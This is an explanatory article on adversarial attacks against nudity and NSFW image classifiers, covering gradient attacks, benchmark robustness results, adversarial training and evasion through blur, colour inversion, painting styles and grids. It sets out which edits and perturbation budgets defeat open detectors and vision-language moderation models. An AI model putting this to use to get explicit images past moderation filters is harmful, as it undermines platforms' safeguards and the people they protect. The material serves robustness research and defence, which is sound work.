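# Adversarial attacks on nudity and NSFW image classifiers

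## How NSFW classifiers work and what counts as an attack

An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier is a computer model that scores or labels an image for nudity or sexual content. Social networks, marketplaces and image hosts run these classifiers on uploaded images because human review of every image would be too slow and expensive. Some operators run an open model on their own machines, while others send images to a moderation API, a commercial service that returns labels or scores. An adversarial attack alters an image so that the classifier stops flagging it but a person can still recognise what it shows. The alteration can be a computed change of a few brightness levels per pixel or a simple edit such as a blur or colour filter.

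### From upload to decision

The server first decodes an uploaded picture from a compressed file into a grid of pixels with red, green and blue values. Most classifiers take input of one fixed size, so the server then resizes the grid. *Open-NSFW 2*, a Keras programming library version of Yahoo's 2016 classifier, resizes the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, saves it as a JPEG in memory and reloads it, cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels, reorders the colour channels and subtracts from each channel its average over the training images. The developer calls the JPEG step "mysterious" but keeps it because it affects the result. A shorter routine without it gives different scores for the same picture, so the score depends on the preparation as well as the model. This network receives a 12-megapixel photograph as about 50,000 pixels, so most fine detail is lost before scoring.

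The network then passes the pixels through layers of learned filters and ends in a score. In Yahoo's model, as *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* explains, the score comes from two output neurons, one for explicit pictures and one for safe ones. Call their values a and b. A function named softmax combines them:

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

The score depends only on the difference a − b. It is 0.5 when the two values are equal and 0.8 when the explicit neuron's value is about 1.4 higher. The score can fall because the evidence of nudity weakens, or because something else in the picture (pastoral scenery, in this model) raises the safe neuron's value.

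A website turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold, above which it treats an image as unsafe. In its documentation for *open_nsfw*, Yahoo describes scores under 0.2 as probably safe and scores over 0.8 as very probably NSFW, and lets developers divide the range between as they like. Yahoo doesn't recommend a single threshold. It advises developers to collect test images that fit their own definition of acceptable content, draw an ROC curve and pick a threshold from it. An ROC curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of explicit images caught against the share of harmless images wrongly flagged, and lowering the threshold raises both.

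The threshold also determines how much work an attacker has to do. With a cut-off of 0.8, the classifier flags both an explicit picture that scores 0.83 and one that scores 0.999, but the attacker has to reduce the difference a − b by 0.2 for the first and by 5.5 for the second.

When a picture scores above the threshold, the platform may block it, put a warning label on it or send it to a person for review. Yahoo advises human moderation for edge cases. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers of its image service, Rekognition, write rules for which pictures go to reviewers. One example in AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* sends reviewers every picture that has a moderation label with a confidence of 75 or more, and another sends them a random 5% of all results. An edited picture that receives no moderation label can't trigger the first rule,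 so it can reach a reviewer only through the random sample.

### The main designs

Yahoo engineers Jay Mahadeokar and Gerry Pesavento announced open_nsfw on 30 September 2016 and said they knew of no earlier open-source model for identifying NSFW images (The Register, 2016). The model is based on a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input so that very deep networks remain trainable. Yahoo used a slim version with 50 layers and half the usual number of filters. It trained the network first on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday classes, and then fine-tuned it (continued the training) on pictures that editors had marked as suitable or unsuitable for work. Yahoo never released those pictures. It intended the model only for pornographic images and lists sketches and cartoons among the things the model does not address. Alecci,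 Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, date the original project's archiving to 18 October 2019. The model is still available in *Open-NSFW 2* and in the Wolfram Language, where Wolfram's *"NSFWImage" (Built-in Classifier)* runs on Yahoo's network.

The name NudeNet refers to two different models. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, tested a NudeNet model that classifies the whole image as explicit or not. Its developers trained it from scratch on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. The current package, *NudeNet* 3.4.2, instead contains a detector, which returns a list of body parts, each with a score and a box marking its location. The 18 labels include exposed and covered versions of the same part, as well as faces and feet, so a developer has to decide which labels, at which scores, make an image unacceptable.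 Results for the older whole-image model do not automatically hold for the detector.

A third group of classifiers is built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the version used here) that places pictures with similar content close together. A small network then reads the embedding and returns a score from 0 to 1. LAION, which publishes large image datasets, used such a detector to score the images in its own collections. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, part of a tool for cleaning training data, still downloads LAION's detector and applies a default threshold of 0.5, which NVIDIA advises users to adjust after looking at a sample of scores. Because the small network's only input is the embedding, any edit that shifts the embedding far enough will change the score, whatever the picture looks like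 to a person.

Commercial moderation APIs hide the model and return only its outputs, in forms that vary by vendor. Amazon Rekognition returns a hierarchy of named labels, each with a confidence score. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, it omits labels under 50% unless the customer sets another minimum. In February 2024, AWS announced an update that extended the hierarchy from two levels to three, added 26 labels and enabled the service to recognise animated and illustrated content (AWS, 2024). According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, Google's service rates each image in five categories, including "adult", "racy" and "medical", using likelihood words from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY rather than numbers. Hive, a smaller vendor, runs several independent classifiers on each picture. A high score for "no sexual activity" therefore does not mean a picture is clean,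 because the same picture can score just as high for nudity, according to Hive's *Visual Moderation*.

OpenAI's free omni-moderation service, built on the general-purpose model GPT-4o, returns an overall yes or no called "flagged", plus a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. It accepts both text and images, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures only for text, so customers have to measure its accuracy on images themselves. Amazon and Google have disclosed too little about their moderation services for outsiders to tell what kind of model they use.

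The categories also differ between vendors. OpenAI defines its "sexual" category by purpose, as content meant to arouse sexual excitement, and exempts sex education and wellness. NudeNet's detector flags bare skin whatever the purpose. A nude in an anatomy lesson could therefore trigger NudeNet but not OpenAI's classifier, and both would be correct by their own definitions.

The newest design uses a vision-language model, which takes an image and text together and answers in text, instead of a dedicated classifier. Qu and colleagues built three classifiers this way, using GPT-4V (then OpenAI's model for images) and the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They asked each model in three different wordings whether an image was safe, and trained a separate language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. They counted a refusal to answer as unsafe and took the majority of the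 three verdicts as the result.

GPT-4V recognised sexual images best, with an F1 score of 0.847, compared with 0.738 for LAION's detector and 0.624 for NudeNet. (F1 combines the share of unsafe images a classifier finds with the share of its flagged images that are unsafe; 1 is perfect.) Across all categories of unsafe content, GPT-4V's F1 ranged from 0.61 with the simplest question to 0.71 with the most explicitly worded one. GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes to classify 1,000 images, which made it too expensive and slow for large collections in 2024. Developers have since released open vision-language models made for moderation, such as LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2.

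### Classification and hash matching

Platforms also use hash matching, a second automatic check that is easy to confuse with classification. A program computes a compact fingerprint, or hash, of the uploaded picture and looks for it in a list of hashes of images that somebody has already judged unacceptable. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file. A perceptual hash reflects the picture's coarse appearance, so a resized or recompressed copy produces nearly the same hash, and the program treats hashes with small differences as a match.

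Matching against a list doesn't assess whether an image contains nudity. A new photograph passes, however explicit it is, because it isn't on the list. A harmless snapshot added to the list by mistake would match every time. Classifiers are needed because most uploads are new. They can assess images that aren't on the list, but they misjudge some of them. The two checks fail separately, so a platform that runs both can still recognise a copy of a listed image that its classifier has let through.

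### What counts as an attack

Alecci and colleagues put the definition in symbols. Let f(x) be the classifier's decision on image x, and T(x) the same image after an edit. The edit succeeds on x if f(x) is "unsafe", f(T(x)) is "safe", and the edited picture still conveys its content to a person. Without the last condition, painting the whole picture black would also succeed.

In most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, the change must also be invisible. Qu and colleagues follow that convention in their robustness tests. They use gradient attacks, which calculate how fast the model's error changes as each pixel changes, then shift the pixels in the direction that most increases the error. A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the change to any one pixel. Theirs was 0.01, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 1% of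 the full range.

Invisible changes are convenient for researchers because they cannot alter the correct label, so nobody has to check every altered image. They also suit attacks in which a victim might inspect the picture and become suspicious. Neither reason matters much to someone uploading explicit images. The intended viewer wants the content and may put up with grain or strange colours, and often no person looks at the picture between upload and publication. A colour negative changes almost every pixel by far more than any usual ε, yet a viewer can still tell what it shows. The attacker can therefore use many visible changes too, and many of these are simple edits, meaning ordinary image changes that require no knowledge of the classifier.

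Visible edits make a picture less attractive, and they give users who report posts, and the moderators who read the reports, something to notice. The definition of an attack also has a grey area, because a photograph edited to look like an oil painting may no longer be unsafe. Qu and colleagues call this an open question. They judged pictures by what they depict, whatever the style, and in their own experiment on style they checked the altered versions by hand and discarded those whose content had changed.

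Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can therefore compute gradients. Anyone who downloads open_nsfw, NudeNet or LAION's detector can do this. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, as with the commercial services, which is why Qu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of their gradient tests. An attack computed on a substitute model may also work on the target, but Alecci and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attacks transferred much less well when the two models differed in architecture or training data. An ordinary uploader knows even less, since a platform usually shows only whether the post stays up, without labels or scores.

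The opposite error is flagging a harmless picture, such as a medical photograph or a photo of a mother breastfeeding. These false alarms limit how far a platform can lower the threshold to protect itself. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 uploads are explicit and the classifier catches 900 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,000 harmless pictures, it raises 990 false alarms, more than its 900 correct flags.

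### How researchers measure success

The usual figure is the attack success rate: of the images flagged before alteration, the share no longer flagged afterwards.

attack success rate = (images flagged before the edit but not after) / (images flagged before the edit)

The attack success rate leaves out explicit images that the classifier missed before the attack. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 explicit images and the classifier flags 900. If 90 of those 900 pass after an edit, the attack success rate is 10%. But the classifier had already missed 100 images, so up to 190 get through after the edit. The total may be lower because an edit can also push a missed image over the threshold. Suppose a worse classifier flags only 500 of the 1,000, and 25 of those pass after the same edit. Its attack success rate is 5%, half that of the first, but up to 525 explicit images get past it. The rate measures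 how stable a classifier's decisions are. Judging how well the classifier works as a filter also requires knowing how many images it missed at the start.

The rate also depends on what a study counts as "flagged". Amazon's and Google's services return no overall yes or no, so Alecci and colleagues had to choose a rule for each. They counted an image as unsafe for Amazon if the service returned any moderation label, and for Google if at least one of the categories they considered was rated LIKELY or VERY_LIKELY. Under the Google rule, a drop from LIKELY to POSSIBLE counts as a successful attack, even though a more cautious platform that acts on POSSIBLE would still have caught the image. They used each service's own decision on the unaltered image as the baseline, rather than the dataset's label, so that disagreements over policy would not look like successful attacks.

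Qu and colleagues report robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly before alteration that are still classified correctly afterwards. It covers both safe and unsafe images. If the first invented classifier is also tested on 1,000 harmless pictures and correctly passes the same 950 before and after the edit, its robust accuracy is (810 + 950) / (900 + 950), or 95%, even though it now misses one in ten of the explicit pictures it used to catch. Qu and colleagues treat robust accuracy as one minus the attack success rate, which is right for their purposes because they also count an attack as successful when it makes a safe picture look unsafe. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Alecci and colleagues.

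A person must also still be able to recognise the altered picture. Asking people about hundreds of thousands of images is impractical, so Alecci and colleagues used MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), a measure that Zhou Wang, Eero Simoncelli and Alan Bovik published in 2003. It compares two images patch by patch for contrast and for structure, meaning how closely the pattern of light and dark in one patch follows the pattern in the other. It repeats the comparison at several reduced sizes, adds a comparison of brightness at the smallest size, and multiplies the results. Identical images score 1. To keep an edit from succeeding simply by destroying the picture, Alecci and colleagues set a minimum MS-SSIM value. For each picture and each adjustable edit, such as blur or noise, they kept the strongest version they had tested that scored at least that value, and calculated the success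 rate from those versions.

MS-SSIM only roughly approximates a human viewer's judgement. A black bar over the one explicit detail in a large photograph hardly lowers the score, even though it hides what the classifier should find. A colour negative scores very low on structure because it reverses light and dark in every patch, yet a person recognises the scene at once. Alecci and colleagues applied the similarity limit only to the adjustable edits and reported colour inversion and other fixed edits without it.

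## Gradient attacks on open classifiers

Gradient attacks avoid the problem of measuring similarity by keeping every change too small for a viewer to notice. They require the classifier's weights, so researchers run them on open models. Dedicated NSFW classifiers barely resist the stronger attacks. Some vision-language models and specially trained versions of CLIP are more resistant, but how much more depends on how hard the researchers tried to break them.

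### How the attacks work

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for a given picture. If the correct label is "explicit", the usual loss is −log(score), which is close to 0 when the score is close to 1 and grows as the score falls. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to make the loss larger:

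find the change δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The gradient of the loss has one number per pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel value increases. One backward pass through the network computes all these numbers, using the same procedure that computes weight changes during training.

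Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

FGSM raises a pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. It uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving a pixel by less than ε would leave part of its permitted change unused.

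A gradient is only accurate close to the picture it was computed for, and after a full step of ε the best direction may have changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes a smaller step, computes a new gradient and repeats. If a step moves a pixel further than ε from its original value, PGD puts it back at the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the final losses were all close together. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that other attacks using only gradients would do little better than PGD. The evidence comes from small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

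### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier, which is much simpler than any real NSFW classifier, shows where the effect comes from. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit, which plays the role of the difference a − b in Yahoo's model. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001 and ε is 0.01. If every pixel moves against the sign of its weight, the logit falls by

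0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.5

The attack lowers the logit from about 2.2 to about 0.7, which reduces the score from 0.90 to about 0.67. That is enough to evade a filter that blocks at 0.8 but not one that blocks at 0.5. Doubling the budget would reduce the score to about 0.31.

If each pixel still moves by 0.01 but in a random direction, most of the changes cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute size, the logit typically moves by only 0.01 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.004, and the score stays at 0.90. The aligned change is 388 times as effective as the random one, although the two look equally faint. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that random noise rarely pushes in a harmful direction, so adding it to the training pictures gives little protection.

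They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim by computing exactly where a network changes from one linear piece to the next. The line from a picture to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did, which contradicts the assumption of a single linear region. The example therefore shows how small aligned changes accumulate, but it can't be used to predict how far a real classifier's score will fall.

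### The UnsafeBench test

Qu and colleagues measured that fall for seven open models. To build their dataset, they used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, which indexes pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results by hand. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). After dropping pictures they could not judge, they had 6,098 safe images and 4,048 unsafe ones. The unsafe images fall into eleven categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and spam as well as sexual content.

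To test robustness, they randomly selected 500 images that a model had classified correctly, altered them, and measured the model's robust accuracy, the share it still got right. They ran this test three times for each model, separately for web images and AI-generated ones. Their budget of 0.01 for the alterations is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

NudeNet had the lowest average robust accuracy, at 0.299 on web images and 0.290 on AI-generated ones. The four classifiers that use CLIP averaged between 0.355 and 0.507, and the two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, averaged between 0.563 and 0.725.

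These averages overstate every model's robustness to gradient attacks, because one of the four alterations they cover is Gaussian noise, which is random and uses no gradient. As the linear example would suggest, noise had almost no effect, and six of the seven models kept at least 99.5% of their correct answers. The other three were FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which is a gradient method that looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The table gives robust accuracy on web images for four of the models, and its last column averages only the three gradient attacks.

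| Model | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Published average | Average without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 | 0.066 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 | 0.342 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 | 0.419 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 | 0.651 |

Even without the noise, an average is a poor measure of security because an attacker can choose whichever method works best. Under PGD, each of the five dedicated classifiers kept at most 0.3% of its correct answers. Qu and colleagues conclude that building on a large pre-trained model makes a classifier more robust, because NudeNet, which its developers trained from scratch, did worst on average. NudeNet was the weakest under FGSM, but the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, did worse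 under DeepFool, and none of the classifiers that use CLIP had a real advantage against PGD. LLaVA's result under DeepFool (0.458) is therefore a better measure of its security than its average of 0.725, and InstructBLIP's weakest result is 0.163.

Most of the models were easier to fool with AI-generated images. Under FGSM, for example, LAION's detector kept 0.603 of its correct answers on web images but 0.451 on AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues found that the dedicated classifiers they examined tended to be less confident about AI-generated images to begin with, so a smaller push could reverse the decision. The same FGSM budget also raised the loss more on those images. (They tested changes of artistic style and layout in a separate experiment.)

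The test does not isolate nudity. Qu and colleagues report overall robustness for each model, which covers all eleven categories for the vision-language models but only sexual content for NudeNet. Each model was also tested on a different sample, drawn from the images it had classified correctly. The differences between NudeNet and LLaVA are too large for these problems to explain, but a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more robust.

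*Peningkatan Ketahanan Model Klasifikasi Nude terhadap Serangan Adversarial* (Danatriya, 2024), a thesis at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, applied FGSM to two nudity classifiers based on compact networks and found MobileNet more vulnerable than EfficientNet. The thesis used only this one-step attack, so the difference could disappear under PGD, as CLIP's advantage did.

### Are vision-language models harder to attack?

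The better results for LLaVA and InstructBLIP may partly reflect a weaker attack. A dedicated classifier returns a score, and an attacker can use its gradient directly. These vision-language models return text, which Qu and colleagues passed to a second model that classified it as safe or unsafe. Pushing the model away from its original answer could have produced unrelated text, so they chose a target reply, such as "unsafe", and adjusted the image towards it until the second model classified the answer as the opposite verdict. The attack therefore optimised for one particular wording, although many others would have worked.

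PGD also seems not to have found the worst case, because DeepFool did more damage to both vision-language models, on both web and AI-generated images. If PGD had worked as well here as Mądry and colleagues found it did on smaller networks, it should have done at least about as much damage as DeepFool.

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports a much worse result for Meta's own vision-language model, which was fine-tuned to screen conversations that contain images. The researchers ran PGD on the images in 100 harmful conversations with a budget of 8/255, about three times the one in UnsafeBench. The share of harmful prompts that the model classified as safe rose from 21% to 70%. If the prompts it had already missed stayed missed, the attack reversed 49 of 79 correct decisions, an attack success rate of about 62%. When the model classified the chatbot's reply instead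 of the user's prompt, misses rose only from 6% to 22%, because it could rely on the text of the reply, which a website that checks uploaded pictures would not have.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, did the opposite and made classifiers flag harmless pictures as unsafe. They adjusted each harmless picture so that its embedding in the target model moved towards those of a set of unsafe images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time across four open moderation models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision. They could also choose which kind of unsafe content the model reported, and made LLaVA-Guard label a harmless picture as sexual content in 77.3% of attempts. Someone could use this attack to get other people's posts blocked, or to flood a platform with false alarms until its operators loosen the filter.

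The three studies used different budgets, models and definitions of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Together, they suggest that vision-language models resist very small changes better than dedicated classifiers do, but that a moderately larger budget removes much of this advantage.

### Training a model to resist

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to classify the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

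choose weights θ to minimise the average over training pictures of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is the attack itself, usually solved approximately with PGD. The outer problem is ordinary training on the resulting pictures.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried adversarial training with FGSM, which cut a network's error on attacked images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Danatriya likewise found that FGSM training made both nudity classifiers more resistant. Such results are limited evidence of robustness when the same one-step attack is used in training and testing, because a model can learn to withstand a single step and still fail against PGD.

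Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it normally needs labelled examples. For NSFW detection, that would mean attacking and storing large numbers of explicit images. *Robust CLIP* introduced a method called FARE that needs no labels. Developers keep a frozen copy of the original CLIP image encoder, φ_orig, and train a second copy, φ, with the loss

L(φ, x) = max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

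For each training picture, the inner step looks for the invisible change that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original CLIP encoder's embedding of the clean picture. Training then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance, so that an attacked picture should get nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gave the clean one. According to *Robust CLIP* (2024), the new encoder can replace the original inside a vision-language model because it largely preserves the original embeddings.

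The same four researchers later tested the method on NSFW detection in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). They trained the encoder on ImageNet's everyday photographs, then built a detector that compares each new picture with 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive reference images. The detector assigns the picture the class of the reference image with the most similar embedding. The suggestive class serves as a buffer for uncertain cases.

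Their attacker knew the encoder but not the reference pool, a setting they call grey-box because it lies between white-box and black-box. This is realistic, since many systems use a public encoder with private data. The attacker moved the picture's embedding towards those of a few images from the opposite class, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Before the attack, ordinary CLIP recognised 89.4% of safe pictures and 91.6% of explicit ones. The attack reduced those figures to 1.0% and 4.2%. The robust version started at nearly the same level, 88.6% and 92.2%, but fell only to 50.6% and 75.0%. It classified 18.6% of the attacked explicit pictures as safe and put the other misclassified ones in the buffer class, which a platform could send to human reviewers. Its resistance extended to changes twice as large as those used in training, which had a budget of 4/255.

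The small loss on clean pictures is unusual. The same robust encoders lost accuracy when Croce and colleagues tested them on general image classification. A model trained with a rival method that used ImageNet's labels recognised only 74.2% of clean safe pictures and 79.0% of clean explicit ones, probably because the training had pulled its embeddings towards ImageNet's classes and away from CLIP's original embeddings.

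Croce and colleagues also attacked LAION's detector, which runs a small scoring network on the output of a public CLIP encoder. They gave the attacker access to the encoder but not the scoring network, and dropped the buffer class to make the systems comparable. The table gives the percentage of pictures each system classified correctly.

| System | Safe, clean | Explicit, clean | Safe, attacked | Explicit, attacked |
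|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary CLIP with reference pool | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Robust CLIP with reference pool | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION's detector and robust CLIP together | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

Hiding the scoring network therefore gave only a little protection. In the appendix, Croce and colleagues gave the attacker access to the whole detector, and the detector's accuracy fell to 0% on both safe and explicit pictures. Qu and colleagues found almost the same result for this detector with a budget about a third as large.

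The combined system flags a picture if either detector does. It caught 91.0% of attacked explicit pictures, but it also flagged 10.4% of clean harmless ones, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. On a platform with 99,000 harmless uploads, that would mean about 10,300 false alarms instead of 1,800. LAION might accept losing that many harmless pictures when cleaning a training dataset, because nobody complains when one is missing, but a social network would struggle to accept it. The combination also makes the attack that Shi and colleagues describe easier, since fooling either detector is enough to get a harmless picture flagged. Only 9.3% of attacked harmless pictures passed.

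The figures for robust CLIP come from the grey-box attack, so they are not comparable with the 0% for the fully exposed LAION detector. An attacker who also knew the reference pool could target specific pictures in it and might do better. Croce and colleagues checked that their attack on the robust encoder was not simply too weak, using the related task of judging which of two images looks more like a third. More attack steps barely changed the result, a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero, and a separate attack without gradients found no further failures.

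Qu and colleagues report even higher robustness from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA, on 80% of the UnsafeBench images to name the category of any unsafe content. Its robust accuracy averaged 0.952 on the remaining UnsafeBench images and 0.912 on an outside set of AI-generated images. Those averages include Gaussian noise, but accuracy under the three gradient attacks alone was similar, averaging 0.941 and 0.894.

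PerspectiveVision is unusually resistant for a model that never saw an attacked picture in training. Fine-tuning may have moved most pictures further from the decision boundary. The attack may also have missed changes that would fool the model. Llama Guard 3 Vision and LLaVA-Guard are also fine-tuned vision-language models, and both failed in most cases when other researchers attacked them with larger budgets. PerspectiveVision's result is best treated as provisional until someone attacks the model with a larger budget and runs the kind of checks that Croce and colleagues used.

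### What carries over to closed services

None of these experiments measures how often a gradient attack would get an explicit picture past Amazon's, Google's or OpenAI's moderation service. Without access to the vendor's model, an attacker has to alter the picture using a substitute model and hope that it also fools the vendor's.

Shi and colleagues tested how well their altered pictures transferred between the four open models. Attacks that succeeded at least 75.6% of the time on the model they were made for succeeded only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. The team attributes the drop to the models' different image encoders. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found more transfer, noting that the same altered picture often fools several networks with different designs or training data.

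The transfer rates from Shi and colleagues are probably near the low end of what is possible, because they did not try to make their attack transfer. They considered low transfer an advantage, reasoning that a company attacking a competitor's filter would not want to break its own. An attacker who optimised a picture against several models at once might achieve higher rates. A service that uses a public encoder is also more vulnerable than one with a private encoder, as the grey-box attack on LAION's detector showed.

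The attack also has to work after the picture is uploaded. Croce and colleagues altered pixels at the size the network receives, while an uploader can only alter a file that the service will then decode, resize and perhaps compress again. When Shi and colleagues applied ordinary processing to their altered pictures before classification, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% with JPEG compression, to 67.0% with a Gaussian blur and to 61.4% with another form of smoothing. Routine processing weakens these attacks but doesn't reliably stop them, at least when the attacker has the right model.

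Noise made to disrupt one model sometimes seems to disturb another by accident. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested protective noise that people can add to their photographs to disrupt AI tools that generate fake nudes from them. They scored the results with NudeNet and a program that measures exposed skin. They warn that both may give inconsistent answers on such pictures, and they show examples in which the skin program counted noisy areas as clothing or as nothing, even though the noise was not designed to fool nudity detectors. The examples show a possible source of error, but Qiwei and colleagues do not measure how often it occurs.

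Robustness within a small ε also does not ensure robustness to larger changes. Adversarial training with ε = 4/255 teaches an encoder to ignore faint patterns, but the limited protection this gives covers only images within that distance of the original. Simple edits such as a heavy blur or a colour negative change the image far more than that.

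## Artistic style, grids, crops and overlays

Uploaders can also redraw an explicit photograph as an oil painting or shrink it into one cell of a grid. Open classifiers make more mistakes on such pictures, but the controlled evidence comes from very few images. Many of the mistakes occur on pictures that nobody altered to fool a classifier.

### Repainted photographs and grids

Qu and colleagues collected the sexual images that NudeNet, LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion filter (run on its own as a classifier) had misjudged, clustered them by content and inspected a central image from each cluster. The classifiers often labelled AI-generated images as safe when they showed nudity in an artistic style or were grids of smaller pictures, usually four or nine. They rarely made this mistake with realistic nudity in photographs from the web.

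To test whether style and layout caused the errors, the team chose 20 realistic sexual images and 20 realistic violent ones that the classifiers had identified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each image in an oil-painting style at six strengths, and also built 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 grids from it. After checking the 360 variations by hand for changed content, they kept 17 originals and 153 variations. They tested NudeNet and LAION's detector on sexual content, and Q16, a CLIP-based classifier, on violence. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grid larger.

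Seventeen originals are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and some are violent images, which are not evidence about nudity. If about half were sexual images, each result for a nudity classifier rests on eight or nine originals, and a single picture changes it by 11 to 13 percentage points. The team had also picked images that the classifiers got right, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall or stay the same. The downward trend is more informative than the size of any one drop.

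The manual check also shows how hard it is to repaint a picture without changing its content. The 153 variations are exactly nine for each of 17 originals, so the team probably discarded an original and all its variations if the content of any one had changed. A grid doesn't alter the content, which suggests that the oil-painting edit changed the content of 23 of the 40 pictures at one or more strengths.

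*Pornographic Image Recognition via Weighted Multiple Instance Learning* (2019) tested a simpler change by applying a model trained on colour images to black-and-white copies of its test set. Accuracy fell from about 97% in colour to 90.7%. The model passed 99.1% of the harmless copies but recognised only 82.2% of the pornographic ones, so nearly all the errors were missed pornography.

### Real and AI-generated images

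On the full UnsafeBench collection, several classifiers had lower F1 scores for sexual content on AI-generated images than on images from the web.

| Classifier | F1, web images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector (NSFW_Detector) | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
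| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The two columns come from different pictures, and the people who made the AI-generated ones were not trying to evade these classifiers, so the drops do not measure the effect of an attack.

A more likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it later classifies. NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real-world images. The AI-generated images were noisier and more complex on average, and also differed in style and layout. MultiHeaded, a CLIP-based classifier trained on 800 AI-generated images, did better on AI-generated images than on real ones, as expected if distribution shift is the cause. LLaVA improved even more on AI-generated images without such specialised training, so training data may not explain every difference in the table.

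False alarms can also lower an F1 score, as missed nudity does. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of AI-generated images and their prompts, used an early LAION classifier to mark unsafe content. In a random sample of 5,000 images labelled by hand, only 31.5% of the images the classifier flagged were NSFW. The images came from a server that prohibited NSFW content, so the low share probably reflects in part how few explicit images there were.

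Classifiers still miss nudity in pictures from newer generators. *RISE* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, compared several classifiers with human labels on pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Of the pictures that people had labelled as nudity, NudeNet detected 24%, a CLIP-based classifier 57%, and Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash 71%. The pictures came from attempts to get around the generator's safeguards, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary AI-generated nudes.

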